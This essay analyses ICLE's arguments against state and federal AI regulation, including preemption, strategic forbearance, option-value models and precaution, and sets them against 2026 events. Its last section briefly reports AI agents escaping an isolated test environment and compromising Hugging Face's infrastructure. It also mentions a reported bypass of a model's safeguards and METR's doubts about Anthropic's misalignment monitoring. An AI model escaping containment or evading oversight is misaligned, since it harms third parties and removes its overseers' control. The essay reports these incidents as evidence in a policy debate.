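In October 2025 ICLE asked Congress to preempt state laws on the design, development, training and validation of AI models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety. ICLE's main argument is that a state can burden people who have no vote there. In its view, a developer cannot train a separate model for each state, so one state's rule affects the product everywhere. That state regulates too much because it counts only the local benefits.

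In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork, partly because producers could choose not to sell there. ICLE says AI developers may have no such choice. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, someone in New York may use it and bring it under New York law.

This argument is strong for rules that change how developers train models. It is weaker for ICLE's main example, a California law that makes developers publish documentation about their training data, because developers can do that without retraining their models. The benefits of regulation also cross state lines, since people everywhere can read the documentation and a safety test in one state protects users in the others. A state that ignored those outside benefits would regulate too little.

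Preemption is also a broad ex ante rule. Congress would forbid a class of state laws before anyone knew which of them worked, and would lose the chance to compare states that had made different choices. Hurwitz and Manne ask regulators to design procedures that allow for error, but a single national policy makes mistakes harder to notice. Although ICLE calls its plan "targeted", it adds to this risk by proposing language as broad as that of the Airline Deregulation Act, which courts have read expansively.

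The effect of preemption depends on what states are doing. ICLE cites more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in 2025. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) pointed to a narrower tracker, which covered only bills that applied generally to private organisations. In July it listed 56 bills, of which six had passed. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* found that the largest group, a fifth of the year's bills, dealt with how state agencies use AI. According to *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, roughly three-quarters of the state bills examined were about uses of AI and would be unlikely to face preemption.

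The burden is therefore smaller than the number of bills suggests, but it is still growing. FREOPP, a think tank, counted 24 AI-related laws that California enacted in 2024 and 2025, each with its own definitions and penalties.

ICLE's survey also says that a fraud law can effectively regulate model design if it makes developers jointly liable for customers' misuse, because developers would have to redesign their models to avoid paying. On that view, preemption could remove some liability under state law as well as state rules.

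### From Colorado to Congress

In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to work against those laws. ICLE's *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025) supported the order, on the understanding that federal standards would cover foundation models and states would keep their powers over local harms.

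In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws. ICLE (2026) welcomed its focus on "harms rather than speculative risks" and its reliance on existing institutions, but said that copyright and the limits of state authority still needed to be settled. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, an article on ICLE's blog, Marar (2026), a researcher at another organisation, described the framework as largely a "permissionless innovation" approach.

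According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the framework would also preempt state laws on AI developers' liability. State law provides most liability for accidents in the United States, so this could weaken the remedy ICLE offers in place of advance rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress*, a largely favourable review, noted that the framework contained no transparency or testing requirements for frontier developers. ICLE had asked for such requirements a year earlier.

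Colorado's law, one of ICLE's main examples of the patchwork, required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This is a general standard, although the law also required impact assessments. X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department joined the case and a court blocked enforcement within three weeks. By late June legislators had advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the governor to sign.

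That month two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft Great American AI Act. It would preempt state regulation of model development for three years but leave in place general state laws and state laws on how people use AI. The draft is close to ICLE's proposal, and its time limit would force Congress to revisit the question.

ICLE has not accepted every argument for federal preemption of state AI laws. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that its existing power over deception could override some of these laws. ICLE answered that federal consumer law generally operates alongside state law, and that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey federal law too. Truth on the Market's *The FTC’s AI Accuracy Statement Needs a Fact Check*, a digest of the comments, said that the FTC treated preemption "as more wish than doctrine". ICLE's rejection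 of this weak legal theory counts in its favour, because the theory would have helped it get what it wants, which is fewer state AI laws.

### Licensing through existing law

The federal government has begun to control the release of some top models. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) set up a voluntary review of the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. ICLE's director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, praised the order in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) for rejecting mandatory licences. But he warned that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and become a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies could get through. He also thought models were improving too gradually at finding software vulnerabilities to justify a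 federal review of each release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported. Anthropic withdrew both models. According to CEPA, a think tank, Anthropic said the government had given it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. CEPA adds that the administration later unblocked both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes another company's decision (OpenAI's), at the government's request, to release new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Stout had been right about the danger of gatekeeping,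 although the government used export controls against Anthropic rather than the review process he had criticised.

The episode suggests that existing law is not always the lighter option. After a third party reported a way around Mythos's safeguards, the Commerce Department applied a 2018 statute to one company. This was case-by-case use of existing law, but it still led to a requirement for permission in advance. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the department had left alone. A published licensing rule would have had the costs that ICLE describes, but both companies could have learned from it beforehand which tests their models had to pass.

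## When waiting for evidence is the better choice, and when it is not

ICLE wants governments to rely on existing law at least until they know more about AI, a policy it called strategic forbearance in October 2025. In comments for ICLE (2025), Eric Fruits, Ben Sperry and Kristian Stout proposed that agencies keep enforcing general statutes, gather evidence from AI products in use, and write AI-specific rules only afterwards. They argued that this would not amount to doing nothing, because agencies would run pilot programmes, grant waivers and conditional approvals, and study how systems fail in practice.

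ICLE's economic argument is about option value, the benefit of delaying a decision that is costly to reverse until more is known. Waiting avoids the cost of a rule unless the evidence shows that the rule is needed. ICLE adds that bad rules tend to last, and cites Thierer's view that telecommunications rules in the 1980s and 1990s delayed digital networks and mobile phones.

### What waiting saves and what it risks

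Suppose a new technology is dangerous with probability *p*, and a rule would prevent the harm at an unrecoverable cost K. The regulator can adopt the rule now or wait one period, after which everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, it does harm h1 while the regulator waits, and would do enough harm later to make the rule worth adopting once the danger is known.

Adopting the rule now costs K. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, society suffers h1 and then pays K anyway, so the expected cost of waiting is *p* × (h1 + K). Waiting is therefore cheaper when

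(1 − *p*) × K > *p* × h1.

The left side is the expected saving from not adopting an unnecessary rule, and the right side is the expected harm during the delay. With invented figures of *p* = 0.5 and K = 50, the expected saving is 25, and waiting is the better choice only if h1 is below 50.

| Harm during the delay (h1) | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 35 |
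| 200 | 50 | 125 |

This is the threshold formula for forbidding or allowing conduct, with K as the cost of a false positive and h1 as the cost of a false negative. It leaves out harm after the first period because it assumes the regulator can still stop that harm, and the case for waiting depends heavily on this assumption. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy, a later rule would be useless, and a dangerous model might do another 200 units of harm. Even if h1 is only 20, the expected cost of waiting is then 0.5 × 220 = 110, more than twice the cost of acting. When harm is irreversible, holding a model back also has option value, because the regulator can release it later but cannot recall it once it is out.

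Economists first used the idea in this second way. ICLE cites a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who asked when a society should allow irreversible development of wilderness. They found that uncertainty favours preserving the land, because people can develop it later. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) accordingly counts lost option value as part of the cost of a false negative. ICLE instead treats regulation as the irreversible step. That is legitimate where rules are hard to repeal, but it requires comparing how hard each kind of mistake is to undo, and ICLE considers only mistaken regulation.

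ICLE's proposal that new AI rules expire or face periodic review also weakens the argument for waiting. If repealing an unnecessary rule recovered four fifths of K, the expected saving from waiting would fall from 25 to 5. That is less than the expected harm of 10 in the low-harm case, so acting first would be the better choice.

Waiting must also produce information. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that the regulator learns the truth by the end of the period, and that otherwise it would adopt the rule. The expected saving falls to 7.5, again less than 10. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of learning the truth exceeds 40%.

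Two of the authorities ICLE cites give it less support than it suggests. ICLE quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on situations in which regulators cannot assign probabilities to outcomes. In the same article, Sunstein generally opposes policies built around the worst case, but says they may make sense in such situations. ICLE also quotes Richard Posner's complaint that enforcement agencies and courts "do not move fast enough" in rapidly changing industries. Such slowness is a problem for case-by-case enforcement, which ICLE wants to rely on while waiting for evidence.

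As evidence that premature regulation is expensive, ICLE cites an estimate by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. But the estimate is about conflicting laws, and an early national law could avoid much of that cost.

### The space-launch precedent

ICLE cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as an example of holding off on regulation successfully. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident showed the need. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain consent. The FAA could still license launches, investigate accidents and enforce standards to protect the general public, and injured people could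 still sue.

The act originally deferred these rules until December 2012, not 2023 as ICLE says. Congress extended the deferral several times, and in 2024 moved its end date to January 2028. ICLE says the FAA now has enough flight data to write good standards. If so, the deferral has outlasted its purpose, which is a risk with any policy of waiting that has no firm end date.

ICLE credits the act with helping to create a thriving industry, and cites a world space economy of $613 billion in 2024. Much of that comes from satellite services such as communications and navigation, which the deferral did not cover. Reusable rockets, another of ICLE's examples, mostly carry satellites and cargo. The deferral may have helped companies that fly passengers, but that is a small business, and ICLE does not compare its growth with what would have happened if the rules had come earlier.

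The act is also an odd precedent for an opponent of licensing, because it let adults accept risks to themselves but still required licences for activities that endangered others. The 2014 breakup of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo on a test flight killed one of its two pilots, both of whom had agreed to fly. A similar law for AI would let people try an unreliable chatbot after a warning, but might require a licence for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The act also specified what could end the deferral early, whereas ICLE names no incident or finding that would end forbearance on AI.

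### Weak and strong precaution

ICLE often presents the alternative to forbearance as the precautionary principle, the view that possible serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved it. Kaivanto notes that the principle has more than twenty definitions. The best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that when environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. The strong version, in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, does not mention cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, told a Senate committee that risky activities should wait until science shows that the damage "will not occur", a standard that almost no activity could meet.

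Weak precaution is compatible with the error-cost framework because it requires the benefits of a restriction to justify its costs. Extreme precaution ignores false positives. Kaivanto finds the opposite extreme in the "innovation principle" that the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation proposed for AI. Under this principle, speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. A regulator that followed it literally would ignore any false negative until the harm had happened.

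ICLE warned in 2023 that precaution "would almost certainly stifle" AI, and it had evidence that precaution can cause deaths. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied Japan's decision to shut its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. They also estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

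The Japanese case is a good example of a false positive whose victims are hard to see, and any serious precautionary approach should count them. It is less useful as a guide to new technology, because Japan took away a source of power that people already relied on for heating, whereas delaying a new AI model leaves people with the models they already have. The delay can still lead to deaths if the new model would have found a treatment sooner, but the number is much harder to estimate.

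### Prohibit, release or test

Kaivanto's model gives the regulator three choices. The regulator sees an imperfect test result, which tends to be higher for harmful technologies than for safe ones, and has to choose a cutoff above which to prohibit. The best cutoff depends on the ratio between the expected costs of the two errors,

R = ((1 − *p*) × C1) / (*p* × C2),

where C1 and C2 are again the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If test results for both kinds of technology follow bell curves of equal width, *d* standard deviations apart, the best cutoff is ln(R)/*d* + *d*/2, measured in standard deviations above the average safe result.

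When R is very small, the cutoff is so low that almost any result would lead to prohibition, so the regulator may as well prohibit at once. When R is very large, almost any result would lead to release. Between these extremes, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

The next table applies the formula to invented cases. In these cases, the regulator skips the test if 99% of safe technologies would fail it or 99% of harmful ones would pass.

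| Distance between safe and harmful results (*d*) | Ratio of expected costs needed to decide without waiting |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor test) | About 4 to 1 |
| 1 | About 17 to 1 |
| 2 (better test) | About 770 to 1 |

A better test strengthens the case for waiting. If the test is poor, even a moderate difference in error costs is enough to justify prohibition or release without waiting, depending on which error costs more. Uncertainty therefore justifies waiting only if the regulator has a realistic way to reduce it.

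Kaivanto uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a product under supervision, for a limited time and with few users. These limits keep a mistake from doing too much harm while the regulator learns. Kaivanto doubts that this would work for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, because nobody can list all their uses, so nobody can estimate the cost of each error. The same difficulty affects ICLE's case for releasing them, which also depends on some estimate of those costs.

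*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also recommends testing. In its model, one developer sells a program over two periods, and every additional user adds to a harm that falls on the whole population. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it permits a trial with a limited number of users, then either approves the program for everyone or withdraws it. The regulator sets the size of the trial by weighing what it would learn against the harm the trial would do.

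The developer in this model might voluntarily run a trial, but with too many people, because it bears only part of the harm and is more optimistic than the regulator. Making it pay for all the damage afterwards solves this problem only if it and the regulator agree about the risk. A developer that believes its program is harmless expects to pay nothing, so the threat of liability does not restrain it, even if it could afford to pay.

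ICLE could fairly reply that Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If regulators exaggerate the dangers of new technology, as ICLE thinks they do, compulsory trials will hold back good products. The basic model also leaves out the fixed costs of testing, which burden small firms most, and assumes that the regulator can withdraw the program after the trial. If release is irreversible, the two stages become a single decision, and the regulator should allow release only when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

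ICLE recommends a two-stage process for medical devices that use AI. Regulators would give provisional approval based on promising but limited clinical data, then require monitoring and further studies. The argument for learning in stages also applies to general-purpose models, but ICLE does not support such a process for them, probably because it would add a new rule, whereas for medical devices it would relax an existing one.

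### ICLE on catastrophic risk

In 2023 ICLE rejected fear of a superintelligent AI as a legitimate basis for new regulation. It described the systems of the time as "essentially just advanced prediction engines" and said that comparing the risk from AI to pandemics or nuclear war was "irresponsible". It also worried that doomsday talk would tire the public and make it harder to pass laws against real harms. But ICLE conceded that its presumption might "need to be revisited" as the technology progressed, so its position rested partly on a judgement about what AI could do in 2023.

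The following year ICLE opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Stout signed the *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which ICLE published. The letter said the bill applied the precautionary principle and would make developers "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models.

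That claim overstated the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, answering similar claims from other opponents, noted that the bill had asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The final text required only "reasonable care", a familiar standard from accident law. On Kaivanto's scale, this is much closer to weak precaution than to extreme precaution.

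The letter was more convincing about the bill's thresholds. By then the bill covered only models that passed its computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The signatories warned that falling costs would let a competitor train an equally large model months later without having any duties under the bill. By early 2025 Anthropic had trained a model just below the computing threshold for a few tens of millions of dollars.

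In October 2025 ICLE made the broader claim, without giving a source, that safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety". Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives some support to the part about disclosure. It analyzes SB 53, the narrower law that California passed after the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 makes developers publish their risk assessments and report safety incidents, but Stanford Law School objects that companies have to describe their precautions but not prove that they work. That is a reason to demand better evidence, but it does not show that audits are useless.

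ICLE's claim that safety protocols have little to do with safety also conflicts with its advice elsewhere in the same comments. For medical software that keeps learning, ICLE suggests that regulators approve a manufacturer's system for testing, monitoring and validating updates. It also wants agencies to protect firms from enforcement if they follow specified testing practices. Both proposals assume that such protocols improve safety.

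### The evidence of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, warns that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI capabilities leap suddenly. Tests of hacking ability in 2026 showed such a leap.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the small, weakly defended test network of the UK government's AI Security Institute. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on that network.

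The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do under favourable conditions and do not measure how much damage they will cause. Even so, the results count against Stout's view in June that such abilities were improving too gradually to justify federal review.

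Some failures have also happened outside simulations. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute all disclosed serious containment failures that summer. Regulators can learn from such incidents, as ICLE hopes, but the victims will already have been harmed.

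In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

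A low current risk means a small h1, which favours waiting. But if the methods might miss a rise in risk, waiting is less likely to reveal the truth in time, and METR's explanation gives little reassurance about more capable models. The review also bears on ICLE's view of audits, because Anthropic's own assessment was weak, as ICLE might have predicted, but an outside evaluator found the weaknesses. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was worse than public evidence suggested.

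Governments that wait may also end up making rules in a hurry. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* traces the US government's improvised licensing in June to Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos in early April. Until then, the administration had firmly favoured innovation. The option-value model assumes that a regulator that waits will choose a better rule later because it has more information, but a regulator that acts in a crisis may choose a worse rule even if it knows more.

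ICLE does not appear to have revised its view of catastrophic risk. When it welcomed the White House framework in March 2026, it still contrasted harms with speculative risks. It also approved of the June order's emphasis on using AI for defence, so it accepts that advanced models raise security problems that deserve federal attention. But ICLE said in 2023 that its presumption might need revisiting, and it does not seem to have revisited it or explained what evidence would change its mind.
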